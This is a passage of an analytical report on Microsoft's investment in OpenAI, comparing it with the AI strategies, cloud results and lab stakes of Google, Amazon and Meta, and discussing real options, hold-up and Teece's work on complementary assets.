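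Microsoft's early lead in AI coding tools was in suggesting lines of code. That lead mattered less once programmers could hand over whole tasks, and rivals caught up. Anysphere, a start-up, built an editor called Cursor from the open-source code of Microsoft's editor, VS Code, and let users choose between models from several labs. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code and OpenAI released Codex, agents that can edit many files, run the tests and fix what fails.

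The newer products grew very fast. Anysphere announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, and three months later Anthropic said Claude Code's was above $2.5 billion. Microsoft doesn't publish a comparable figure for GitHub Copilot. It said in July 2026 that Copilot had 50 million users, but not how many pay.

Agents also made GitHub Copilot's flat monthly price a problem. Suggesting a few lines of code takes little computing, but an agent may call a model hundreds of times to finish one task, so a heavy user can cost more to serve than the subscription brings in. In June 2026 Microsoft began charging for usage as well. Copilot revenue then rose more than 60% in one quarter, and its margins improved. Programmers evidently valued the product enough to pay more, but the increase came partly from the price change, so Microsoft can't repeat it every quarter.

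Microsoft also earns something when its rivals succeed. Nadella said every major coding agent runs on GitHub, and that one in three pull requests there (proposals to change a project's code) now involves an agent. Microsoft could lose its lead in coding assistants and still own GitHub, where the assistants do much of their work.

### Search and chat

In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in Bing that ran on GPT-4, five weeks before OpenAI announced the model. No other company had anything as good in a search engine, and Nadella hoped to win users from Google.

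Bing has gained market share since, but slowly. Nadella said in July 2026 that Bing and Microsoft's Edge browser had both taken share for five straight years. Those gains began in about 2021, well before the chatbot, so AI can't fully explain them. Google still handled around nine-tenths of the world's web searches in 2025, by outside estimates. Excluding what Microsoft pays partners for traffic, its search advertising revenue grew 12% in fiscal 2026, and it reported the same rate for the September quarter. This growth is healthy but much slower than Azure's.

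Microsoft fell far behind OpenAI in chatbots. In October 2025 it had 150 million monthly users across all its Copilot products, including those for office workers and programmers, CIO Dive reported. The same month, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Microsoft had been free to offer the same models and promote them through Windows, which runs on most of the world's personal computers, but this was evidently not enough to win over consumers who had already chosen ChatGPT.

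In 2026 Microsoft introduced Web IQ, which supplies AI agents with information from across the web. Its customers include ChatGPT, so some of Microsoft's investment in search now supports a chatbot that has outgrown Microsoft's own.

### Selling against a partner

OpenAI and Microsoft often try to sell an assistant to the same company. Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in its 2024 annual report. The 2026 report describes competitors to Microsoft's AI products in more general terms and adds that many are also "current or potential partners".

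Microsoft is partly protected when a customer buys an AI assistant from OpenAI instead. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue until the payments reach a cap or 2030 ends. Suppose a company spends $100 on an assistant, and the computing costs Microsoft $40 to provide. If Microsoft makes the sale, it has $60 left after paying for the computing. If OpenAI makes the sale and pays Azure $50 for the same computing, Microsoft gets $20 from the revenue share and a $10 margin on the computing, or $30 in total.

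| What the customer buys | What Microsoft earns after computing costs |
|---|---|
| Copilot, using an OpenAI model | $60 |
| ChatGPT, running on Azure | $30 |
| ChatGPT, running on another cloud | $20 |
| ChatGPT, running on another cloud after the revenue share ends | Nothing |

Whenever OpenAI makes the sale, Microsoft also has a claim on about a quarter of any profit through its shares. But in this example Microsoft earns twice as much from selling Copilot as from the best alternative, and it loses its protection when the revenue share ends, so its sales staff have good reason to compete hard with OpenAI's.

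OpenAI has an even stronger incentive to win customers before Microsoft does. When a customer bought $1 worth of OpenAI's output through Azure, OpenAI counted only its share of about 20 cents as revenue, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share in April 2026, so OpenAI now presumably gets nothing from such a sale. If it sells directly, it keeps 80 cents before paying for computing. The April agreement made OpenAI's models cheaper for Microsoft to sell, but it also gave OpenAI more reason to compete with Microsoft for customers.

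### Anthropic as a second supplier

Microsoft had already begun to reduce its reliance on OpenAI's models. GitHub Copilot began offering Anthropic's Claude models in late 2024, and Microsoft 365 Copilot added them in September 2025.

On 18 November 2025, three weeks after OpenAI's restructuring, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Azure computing, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The deal resembled Microsoft's early arrangement with OpenAI, but at most a sixth of Anthropic's promised spending could be Microsoft's own money coming back.

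Microsoft has since become a larger supplier to Anthropic, but not its main one. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft, about 12% of what it has promised to all its computing suppliers. Microsoft has to buy access to Claude, and that access is less privileged than its access to OpenAI's models.

Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic shares in the June 2026 quarter, equal to at least 64% of the total it had agreed to invest. It received no cash from the gain, which could reverse if Anthropic's value fell.

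Anthropic is preparing to list on the stock market. It planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in all, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November. Once the shares trade, Microsoft will probably have to revalue its stake in Anthropic every quarter, which would make its reported profit more volatile.

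Microsoft's stake in Anthropic gives it very little control. Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a separate trust can elect a majority of the directors. Anthropic's non-voting shares belong mainly to "strategic business partners", which presumably include Microsoft. The investment gave Microsoft a financial interest and a customer for Azure, but no prospect of the influence it once had over OpenAI.

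### Is every model substitutable?

Microsoft has models from OpenAI, Anthropic and its own researchers, and it now argues that it doesn't need to depend on any one of them. Nadella told investors in July 2026 that "every model is substitutable".

He was describing how Microsoft builds its products. A program called a harness surrounds the model, collects relevant documents, keeps a record of earlier steps and gives the model tools to act with. If these functions stay outside the model, Microsoft can switch to another model without rebuilding the product. Copilot's "auto mode" chooses a model for each request based on quality, speed and cost.

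Nadella gave two reasons besides saving money for customers to want this. A supplier might withdraw a model, or the model might refuse a legitimate request, such as one from a security team investigating an attack. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* that Nadella also expected companies to favour suppliers that don't use customers' knowledge for their own benefit.

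There is good evidence that models are interchangeable for routine work:

- In the September 2026 quarter, 90% of Copilot queries used auto mode, so most users were content to let Microsoft choose.
- Microsoft found that its small MAI-Code-1-Flash model matched GPT-5.6 in quality on the most common tasks in Excel, at a much lower cost.
- The number of Azure customers building with models from more than one supplier rose fivefold in the first half of 2026.

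The first point is weaker than it looks if auto mode is the default, since few people change defaults. The third could even count against Nadella. Levi Strauss uses both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for more than 1,000 specialised agents, and may well do so because each is better at some tasks. If it considered them equivalent, it would need the second only as a backup.

Models are not interchangeable for difficult work. Microsoft's security system, which Nadella offered as proof of his approach, keeps costs low by sending 90% of its tasks to a small in-house model, but it still needs a frontier model for the hardest 10%. Microsoft also sells a coding model that it says nearly matches Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price, yet programmers still pay for Opus.

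Microsoft could use any OpenAI model in Copilot for the cost of the computing, yet it chose to pay Anthropic for Claude as well. This is perhaps the best evidence that OpenAI's models did not do everything Microsoft's customers wanted as well as Claude did.

Nadella's claim therefore seems right in a narrow sense. Microsoft can replace any one supplier without its products failing, and customers may barely notice the change on simple tasks. It can't yet replace all the frontier labs at once, because its own models aren't good enough for the hardest work. With two strong suppliers, Microsoft has much more bargaining power than it did in 2023, when only OpenAI's models met its needs.

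If Nadella turned out to be entirely right, cheaper models would leave more of the customer's money for Microsoft, which sells the cloud and the software around them. But labs selling interchangeable products would compete on price and make little profit, which would lower the value of Microsoft's shares in OpenAI. When Karl Keirstead, an analyst at UBS, asked about this exposure on the July call, Hood talked about demand for Azure and did not discuss the shares.

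### After exclusivity

Until 27 April 2026, businesses needed Azure to build on OpenAI's API. Azure's growth sped up once OpenAI could sell through Amazon and Google, as Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* and Microsoft's later results show. This suggests that not many customers had chosen Azure solely for access to OpenAI's API.

| Quarter ending | OpenAI's API exclusive to Azure? | Azure's growth over a year | Paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats |
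|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Yes | 40% | Not published |
| December 2025 | Yes | 39% | About 15 million, implied by later figures |
| March 2026 | Yes | 40% | Over 20 million |
| June 2026 | Until 27 April | 43% | Over 30 million |
| September 2026 | No | 48% | Not published |

Microsoft's June results reassured investors. Its shares rose about 9% in after-hours trading when it announced them, according to Huamani (2026) in *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue*.

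These results rule out a sudden collapse, but they are a poor test of whether exclusivity mattered, because Azure could not meet demand. If a customer had left for Amazon, another would have taken the same chips, and Azure's revenue would barely have changed. While computing capacity is scarce, Azure's growth depends mainly on how quickly Microsoft can install machines. Hood attributed the better-than-expected June figure to more efficient use of existing chips, earlier delivery of new ones, and the new charges for GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft counts as part of Azure.

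OpenAI's own purchases also hide any loss of other customers. They probably accounted for nearly half of Azure's growth in the September quarter, and OpenAI buys that computing whether or not Amazon also sells OpenAI's models. Companies take time to move their software, too, and many had signed multi-year contracts with Azure.

A loss of customers should appear sooner in new contracts than in revenue. Microsoft's backlog of signed contracts fell from $678 billion in June to $677 billion in September. OpenAI would have used up about $8 billion of its commitments between those dates, so if it signed nothing new, the backlog from everyone else grew by about $7 billion. That is growth of less than 2% in the quarter, compared with 25% over the year to June. The slowdown could be an early sign of weaker demand for Azure, but Microsoft normally signs more of its multi-year contracts in the June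 quarter, so slow growth in the September quarter is only weak evidence of it.

Exclusivity was probably worth most in 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI's models were clearly ahead and companies that wanted them had little choice. By April 2026 those companies could buy Claude or Google's Gemini elsewhere, and Microsoft was telling customers to use several models. Microsoft gave up exclusivity when that right was already losing value. The loss will be easier to measure when Azure has spare capacity and must compete for customers who can get OpenAI's models from any large cloud.

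## How have Google, Amazon and Meta fared with other choices?

Google, Amazon and Meta each approached frontier AI differently from Microsoft. Google built its own models and chips, and also bought a large stake in Anthropic. Amazon relied mainly on Anthropic and has now invested in OpenAI too. Meta, which has no comparable cloud business, trained its own models. Google has the best results so far, with a leading model and a cloud business that doubled its revenue in a year, but it also started from the strongest position.

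### Google builds its own

Google's researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and Google had used its own AI chips in its datacentres since 2015, but OpenAI released ChatGPT first. Google hurried to respond with a chatbot called Bard, which made a factual mistake in its first advertisement in February 2023. Google then merged its two AI labs into Google DeepMind and launched the first Gemini models that December.

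By October 2026 the Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Google's models were also processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through its API, more than four times as many as a year before.

Gemini has taken users from ChatGPT in the United States. Comscore, a market-research firm, estimated that Gemini received 30% of the prompts people sent to seven AI assistants in June 2026, up from 17% in January, while ChatGPT's share fell from 70% to 50%. Comscore did not publish its sample sizes or margins of error, but changes this large probably reflect a real shift.

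Google's best models are among the strongest in the world. On 28 October it announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which led one index of AI models, Rijo reported. Google at first limited it to trusted cybersecurity defenders, so most customers could not buy it. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so Carbon may no longer lead.

Google's earnings from the app are much less clear, because it publishes neither the app's revenue nor its number of paying subscribers. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that growth in Google's search revenue slowed to 12% in the September 2026 quarter, from 19% and 17% in the previous two. Some investors fear that AI is hurting the search business, since people who get answers from a chatbot may see fewer advertisements. Google's own models could be contributing to the slowdown, although without them it would presumably lose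 those users to ChatGPT.

The clearest gain is in the cloud. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion in the September quarter, and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). A year earlier, its revenue was growing 34% and its backlog was $155 billion, as PYMNTS's *Pichai Says Gemini App Has 650 Million Downloads* reported. The backlog has since reached $567.7 billion, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026).

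Some of that backlog comes from companies that Google partly owns. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, and Crux AI, a joint venture, has a $16.8 billion contract. If Google counts all of Anthropic's promise, the two deals make up about 24% of the backlog.

Google has been spending more cash than its business produces. Its parent company, Alphabet, made capital expenditures of $51.4 billion in the September quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier, and expects about $200 billion for 2026. Its free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for long-lived assets, was minus $9.1 billion. Alphabet had raised $84.8 billion by selling new shares in June. It has also promised suppliers $924.4 billion and guaranteed up to $98.5 billion of other companies' costs for datacentres and power equipment, Rijo reported. Its shares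 fell more than 11% in after-hours trading when it announced these results.

### What in-house chips save

Google calls its AI chips tensor processing units (TPUs). It does not publish how much they save, but most of the saving must come from not paying Nvidia's markup. In recent years Nvidia has kept roughly three-quarters of its revenue after paying the direct costs of its products.

Suppose Nvidia makes a chip for $10,000 and sells it for $40,000. Another company designs its own chip that does the same work and pays a design partner and a manufacturer a total of $20,000 per chip, halving its chip bill. If chips are two-thirds of the cost of a datacentre, the datacentre costs a third less. But the company also has to pay the engineers who design the chip and write its software, perhaps billions of dollars over several generations, so designing its own chip is worthwhile only if it needs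 a great many.

Google Cloud's operating margin rose from about 24% to 36% in a year while its AI sales surged. Cheaper chips could explain the increase, but so could a shortage of computing capacity, because customers pay more when they have few alternatives. Google still buys Nvidia's chips too, since many cloud customers have written their software for them.

Amazon's two main in-house chips are Graviton, for general computing, and Trainium, for AI. Customers who used them saved more than $2 billion in the September quarter, according to 鲍 in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese report on Amazon's earnings call. Amazon estimated that figure, which covers only its customers' savings, and its own could be larger or smaller. The company plans to offer Trainium outside its own cloud by the end of 2027, so it evidently thinks other datacentre owners will want it.

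### The stakes in Anthropic

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion. Amazon and Google together own 28% of it. The figures in the table come from *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), except for the multiples, which are each stake's value divided by its cost.

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
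| Part of Anthropic | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Money invested | About $18 billion | About $33 billion |
| Value at the listing price | $161 billion | $147 billion |
| Multiple of the money invested | 9 | 4.5 |
| Anthropic's minimum cloud spending | $110 billion, to April 2036 | $121.3 billion, to July 2033 |

Google's multiple is lower partly because it invested a large amount recently. It bought about $10 billion of its Anthropic shares at the listing price and had made no gain on them. In April 2026 it agreed to invest another $10 billion at a valuation of $350 billion, and up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026).

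The table understates Amazon's position because it leaves out notes, a form of loan, that Amazon can convert into Anthropic shares. If Amazon converted them all, it would own 23.6% of the company, worth about $289 billion at the listing price, or 16 times what it has invested. It can't convert them all yet, because the notes allow conversion only while its stake is at or below 12%.

Microsoft's OpenAI stake is worth about 26 times what it cost, a better return per dollar than Amazon and Google have made on their Anthropic stakes. But the valuations of Amazon's and Google's stakes are a little more reliable, since anyone can now buy and sell Anthropic shares. Both companies would still have trouble selling stakes of this size at the market price.

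Amazon's and Alphabet's stakes in Anthropic have distorted their profits far more than OpenAI has distorted Microsoft's. Microsoft uses the equity method for OpenAI, whereas Amazon and Alphabet record a gain when Anthropic's share price rises. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet booked $99 billion of investment gains in the June 2026 quarter, mainly from Anthropic and SpaceX. Those gains accounted for $6.26 of its $9.11 in earnings per share. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also sells an AI model called Grok, so Google has a financial interest in two rival labs.

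In the next quarter Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings. Its net income fell 24% although its operating income rose 30%.

Fortune (2026) pointed out that the gains are partly circular. When Amazon or Google invests in Anthropic or promises it computing capacity, it helps raise Anthropic's valuation and then books the increase on its existing shares as profit. Microsoft mostly avoids this problem because it accounts for its OpenAI stake under the equity method.

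Neither Google nor Amazon has a vote at Anthropic, and Google's contract limits its stake to 15%, according to Fortune (2026). Their commercial rights also look weaker than Microsoft's were. Neither has announced a licence like the one Microsoft has to OpenAI's models. They keep a fee when customers buy Claude through their clouds, whereas Microsoft's revenue share also covers sales OpenAI makes elsewhere.

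Those fees are still valuable. Sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 47% in 2025, and were 44% in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Lichtenberg, citing Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic's payments to its resellers rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026.

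The arrangement also has drawbacks for Anthropic, which warned investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and terms on their platforms and might give computing power to their own models first. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry into these partnerships as the agency's chair, told Axios that they create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

### Amazon backs two labs

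Amazon's approach was the closest to Microsoft's. It began investing in Anthropic in 2023 and became its main cloud provider, but Google also invested in Anthropic and resold its models, so Amazon was never their only seller.

Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's own AI chip, Trainium, while it is not clear that OpenAI relies on Microsoft's chips to the same degree. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips to train and run Claude. It promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Having such a demanding customer helps Amazon find faults in its chips and persuade other buyers that they work.

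Anthropic has also agreed to take 5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom, according to a funding statement published by GIC, a Singaporean state investor. If Trainium fell behind, Anthropic could move work to other chips, but it would still have to meet the minimum spending it has promised Amazon.

Amazon (2026) announced that revenue at its cloud business, AWS, grew 39% in the September quarter to $46.0 billion, the fastest growth in nearly five years. AWS's operating profit rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

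To supply that growth, Amazon plans $220 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). The planned spending includes robots and satellites as well as datacentres. Its free cash flow over the latest twelve months was minus $42.4 billion, and its shares fell 7% in after-hours trading.

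In February 2026 Amazon also agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI said Amazon would pay $15 billion at first and the other $35 billion later, "when certain conditions are met". Jassy told CNBC that he expected OpenAI to be "one of the very big winners" in the long term.

Amazon paid much more than Microsoft for a much smaller share of OpenAI. At the $852 billion valuation of OpenAI's March funding round, Amazon's $50 billion buys less than 6%. Microsoft has paid $11.9 billion and owns about a quarter. Microsoft took the greater risk, since it first invested when OpenAI had almost no revenue, while Amazon could wait to see whether the technology sold.

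In return, OpenAI extended an existing $38 billion contract with AWS by $100 billion over eight years, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Partners with Amazon and Microsoft*, and agreed to use 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. If Amazon pays the full $50 billion, its investment will equal 36% of the $138 billion that OpenAI has promised to spend with AWS. This arrangement is much more circular than Microsoft's has become.

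AWS can now sell most of what was once exclusive to Microsoft. By October its Bedrock service, which runs AI models for other businesses, offered GPT-6 Astra and three other recent general-purpose models from OpenAI, along with four Claude models. Amazon had also begun a public preview of a service for building agents with OpenAI's technology. AWS remains the only third-party cloud provider allowed to distribute OpenAI's Frontier platform. The amount of text Bedrock processes grew nearly seventeenfold in a year.

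Jassy reportedly expects six to eight comparable frontier models to exist within two or three years, and most businesses to use several of them. If he is right, the seller with the widest choice of models and the most computing capacity will do well, regardless of who trained the models. This is close to Nadella's view that models are substitutable.

Backing two labs spreads Amazon's investment risk, but leaves its cloud dependent on both. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to spend at least $248 billion on AWS in total, including what they have already spent. That equals about 43% of AWS's $578 billion backlog. OpenAI alone accounted for nearly the same share of Microsoft's backlog in December 2025. A failure at one lab would hurt Amazon less, but a general fall in investors' enthusiasm for AI could hurt it just as much.

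Amazon trains its own models too. It launched its Nova family in December 2024 and promoted it largely on low prices, as Microsoft later did with many of its MAI models. The OpenAI deal suggests Nova has not been enough even for Amazon's own products, because OpenAI will help develop customised models for them.

### Meta starts again

For a long time, Meta let anyone download its Llama models. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the largest version of Llama 3.1 as the first open model at the frontier.

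The next generation was a disappointment. Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025, and one of them ranked second on LMArena. But Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Meta also postponed Behemoth, a much larger model it had announced.

Zuckerberg responded by hiring. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

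Even Meta, which was the most committed to building its own models, bought a minority stake in Scale AI, though mainly to hire one person. It paid more for that stake than Microsoft has paid into OpenAI in seven years. Microsoft's deal with Inflection cost far less, at $650 million.

About 16 months later, in October 2026, Meta launched Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model, although Zuckerberg had used nearly the same label for Llama 3.1. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the personal AI agent that Meta launched in August. That is a quick start for a new product, but it equals about 1% of Gemini's monthly user count, and Meta can advertise Muse to the 3.64 billion people who use its apps each day.

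Meta's capital expenditure was $34.9 billion in the September quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier, and the company expects a total of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Its free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion.

A cloud provider that builds too much computing capacity can rent the excess to other companies. Meta has no established cloud business, so it has to recover its spending through advertising, subscriptions or new products. Its revenue grew 26%, and better AI probably helped it choose posts and advertisements, but this work doesn't necessarily need a frontier language model. Zuckerberg plans to make Muse use computing ten times as efficiently within a year and expects Muse to become highly profitable within several years, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026).

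Meta also buys computing power from other companies. It signed a new agreement with AWS in the autumn of 2026, so some of its AI spending becomes Amazon's revenue.

### The four companies together

The capital expenditure and cloud growth figures below are for the quarter to September 2026. The longer share-price comparison leaves out dividends and runs from 22 July 2019, the day Microsoft announced its first investment in OpenAI, to December 2025.

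| | Microsoft | Google (Alphabet) | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money in outside labs | $11.9 billion in OpenAI, and a smaller sum in Anthropic | About $33 billion in Anthropic | About $18 billion in Anthropic; up to $50 billion in OpenAI | None in a frontier lab |
| Own frontier model | Close, but not yet on sale | Gemini 4 | No; Nova competes on price | Muse Wonder, by Meta's account |
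| Own AI chip | Maia | TPU | Trainium | MTIA |
| Capital expenditure | $45.2 billion | $51.4 billion | $75.9 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Cloud growth over a year | 48% (Azure) | 103% | 39% | No comparable business |
| Share price, July 2019 to December 2025 | 3.5 times | 5.5 times | 2.3 times | 3.3 times |
| Shares after the latest results | Up 4% | Down 11% | Down 7% | Up 3% to 5% |

Microsoft's capital expenditure was 49% of its revenue in the quarter, compared with 40% at Alphabet, 38% at Amazon and 54% at Meta. Microsoft was spending partly to supply OpenAI and other cloud customers, but Alphabet and Amazon were also supplying frontier labs through their clouds.

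Google Cloud grew fastest partly because it was the smallest of the three clouds a year ago. Its quarterly revenue also rose the most in dollars, by about $15.5 billion, compared with $13 billion at AWS and $10.8 billion at Azure. The comparison slightly favors Google because its cloud figure includes office software and Azure's does not.

The share prices are a poor guide to the AI strategies. Alphabet's return also reflects search and YouTube advertising, and Amazon's reflects online shopping. The period also ends before Microsoft's large fall in January 2026. The movements in the last row show only how each company's results compared with what investors expected that day.

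### Limits of the comparison

Four companies are too few to tell good strategy from luck. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all bought into labs that later became worth more than a trillion dollars, but comparing today's winners leaves out most of the investments that failed. A stake in Inflection, for example, would also have looked sensible when it raised $1.3 billion in 2023, and nine months later Microsoft hired away most of its staff.

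The four companies also had different options in 2019. Google could build because it already had researchers, chips and years of experience training large models, while Scott thought Microsoft was several years behind. Google's success is therefore weak evidence that Microsoft would have succeeded by building. Meta is perhaps a closer parallel, because it had a respected research lab and plenty of money and still had to start again in 2025. But Meta had no cloud customers to help pay for its datacentres, and it gave its models away, so it is an imperfect comparison too.

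None of the companies followed one strategy for long. Google's cloud business gained from Gemini, TPUs and Anthropic's purchases at the same time. If Anthropic spread its minimum spending evenly until 2033, it would pay Google about $4 billion a quarter, equal to roughly 25% of the increase in Google Cloud's revenue over the past year. The actual figure could be much lower, since much of the capacity Anthropic has ordered is not ready yet. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how much of the growth came from Google building its own models and how much came from its stake in Anthropic.

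## Under what conditions does a stake beat building?

A stake tends to beat building when a company is far behind the leading labs but owns something they need, such as datacentres or a large sales network. Building tends to be better once the company has a realistic chance of success, because the company then keeps all of the lab's value instead of about a quarter. With round numbers close to Microsoft's, building beats a stake when the in-house chance of success is above about 24%, roughly half of OpenAI's chance in the same calculation.

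### A small stake as an option

A call option is the right to buy something later at a set price. The holder can wait for news and buy only if the news is good. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, applied this reasoning to business investments, and economists now call such investment opportunities "real options".

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 on average after paying for the factory. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 in today's money. By waiting, the company misses the first year's sale but avoids owning a factory whose widgets sell for $50.

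Waiting is therefore better here, even though building now is profitable. If the factory cost less than $642, the missed sale would outweigh the benefit of waiting, and the company should build at once. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) found that under reasonable assumptions a company should wait until an irreversible project's benefits are twice its costs.

Pindyck makes an exception for cases where a rival could take the market first. Microsoft had that worry in 2019 because Google was ahead. A small stake lets a company stay involved while it waits, paying a modest sum to learn whether the technology works and putting off large spending that it could not recover. *The Options Approach to Capital Investment* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1995) explains research spending in a similar way: it can look unprofitable by itself but still be worthwhile because it shows the company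 whether to make the next investment.

Microsoft's first $1 billion fits this description quite well. It could have stopped there, but it added more in 2021 and 2023 as the evidence improved. Its option was weak, though, because Microsoft apparently had to negotiate a new price for each later round, apart from the second billion in the 2019 agreement. OpenAI therefore kept part of the gain from the good news.

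Microsoft also had no right to buy the whole company, although investors often use such an option to make a full acquisition. Kogut (1991), in *Joint Ventures and the Option to Expand and Acquire*, studied 92 manufacturing joint ventures and found that unexpected market growth made an acquisition more likely. Teece, in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, describes two stakes that IBM took in the 1980s. IBM bought 15% of Rolm, a maker of business phone systems, in 1983 and the rest a year later. It also bought 12% of Intel but was unlikely to go further, partly because their cultures did not fit.

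A deeper objection to treating Microsoft's stake as an option rests on *What makes and what does not make a real option?* (2009), which proposes that real options theory explains the size of a company's stake only when the uncertainty is outside the partners' control. A widget maker can learn next year's price by waiting, but someone had to train a much larger language model to learn whether it would work. Microsoft's money and computers helped produce OpenAI's success, so the company was paying for part of that success as well as for information about it.

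### Hold-up and the limits of contracts

Partners cannot foresee everything when they sign a contract. If one of them has since made an investment that is worth much less outside the partnership, the other can demand better terms. Economists call this hold-up. Oliver Williamson, whose Nobel lecture was *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), was one of the first to use hold-up to explain why companies make some things themselves instead of buying them.

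*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. The owners sign a long-term contract for coal of a certain quality, but they cannot list every possible impurity. Ten years later, ash content turns out to matter. The contract allows the mine to supply high-ash coal, and the mine's owner asks a high price to switch to coal with less ash. The plant's owner has to pay, since bringing coal from elsewhere would cost even more.

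The plant's owner could have avoided this by buying the mine. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) defines ownership as the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. But the purchase also gives the mine's manager less reason to look for new ideas, because she is now an employee who needs permission to try one and may not be rewarded for it.

The 2026 dispute over Amazon's "Stateful Runtime Environment", which the companies settled by renegotiating, was a clear case of an incomplete contract.

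Hold-up can also work against the lab. While OpenAI could use only Azure, Microsoft was in a position to demand better terms from it. FTC staff warned that partnerships like this one may raise a lab's cost of switching suppliers, according to MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025).

Hart points out that the plant's owner could instead build halfway between several mines and accept higher transport costs. Microsoft has done something similar by designing Copilot to work with several labs' models and Azure to run all of them. Nadella defended this approach in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that if a company designs its datacentres around one model, a single change in how labs build models could make the whole network layout useless.

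This flexibility means giving up some efficiency. In June 2026 Nadella told Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, that a company should not design AI chips unless it also builds a model, because the two have to fit each other. Grossman and Hart's theory likewise predicts that a company will invest more readily in equipment that suits only one model if it controls that model.

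Buying OpenAI outright might not have solved the problem. Hart notes that buying the mine achieves little if nobody can replace its manager, because she can demand a huge pay rise instead. In November 2023 most of OpenAI's staff showed they were willing to leave together. An in-house lab has the same weakness. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in the 2025 interview that Meta had spent more than $20 billion on talent. Still, researchers who leave an in-house lab cannot take the trained model or the datacentre with them.

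Hart's lecture also helps explain what was wrong with the AGI clause. He cites research on venture capital contracts, which often give investors more control if a start-up does badly and less if it does well. These contracts tie control to figures that both sides can check, such as earnings. Microsoft's rights were also due to shrink if OpenAI succeeded, but the original test was whether OpenAI had built AGI, which no accountant could check.

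### Who keeps the profit from an invention?

Teece (1986) argued in *Profiting from technological innovation* that when rivals can easily copy an invention, its inventor may lose the profit to whoever owns the complementary assets. These are the other things needed to sell the invention, such as factories, distribution and repair services.

His best-known example is the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed a lot of training and support to use it, and EMI was not equipped to provide them. Two rivals, General Electric and Technicare, could provide both and could copy the scanner's main features. EMI lost its lead within six years and left the business two years later. The failure of the scanner business forced EMI into a takeover in 1979.

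In AI, the lab is the inventor, and Microsoft owns complementary assets in Azure, Office and its sales force. Teece's reasoning suggests the following:

| | Few companies own the complementary assets | Many companies own them |
|---|---|---|
| **Models are easy to copy** | The asset owners keep most of the profit, so a licence may be enough | Competition passes most of the gain to customers |
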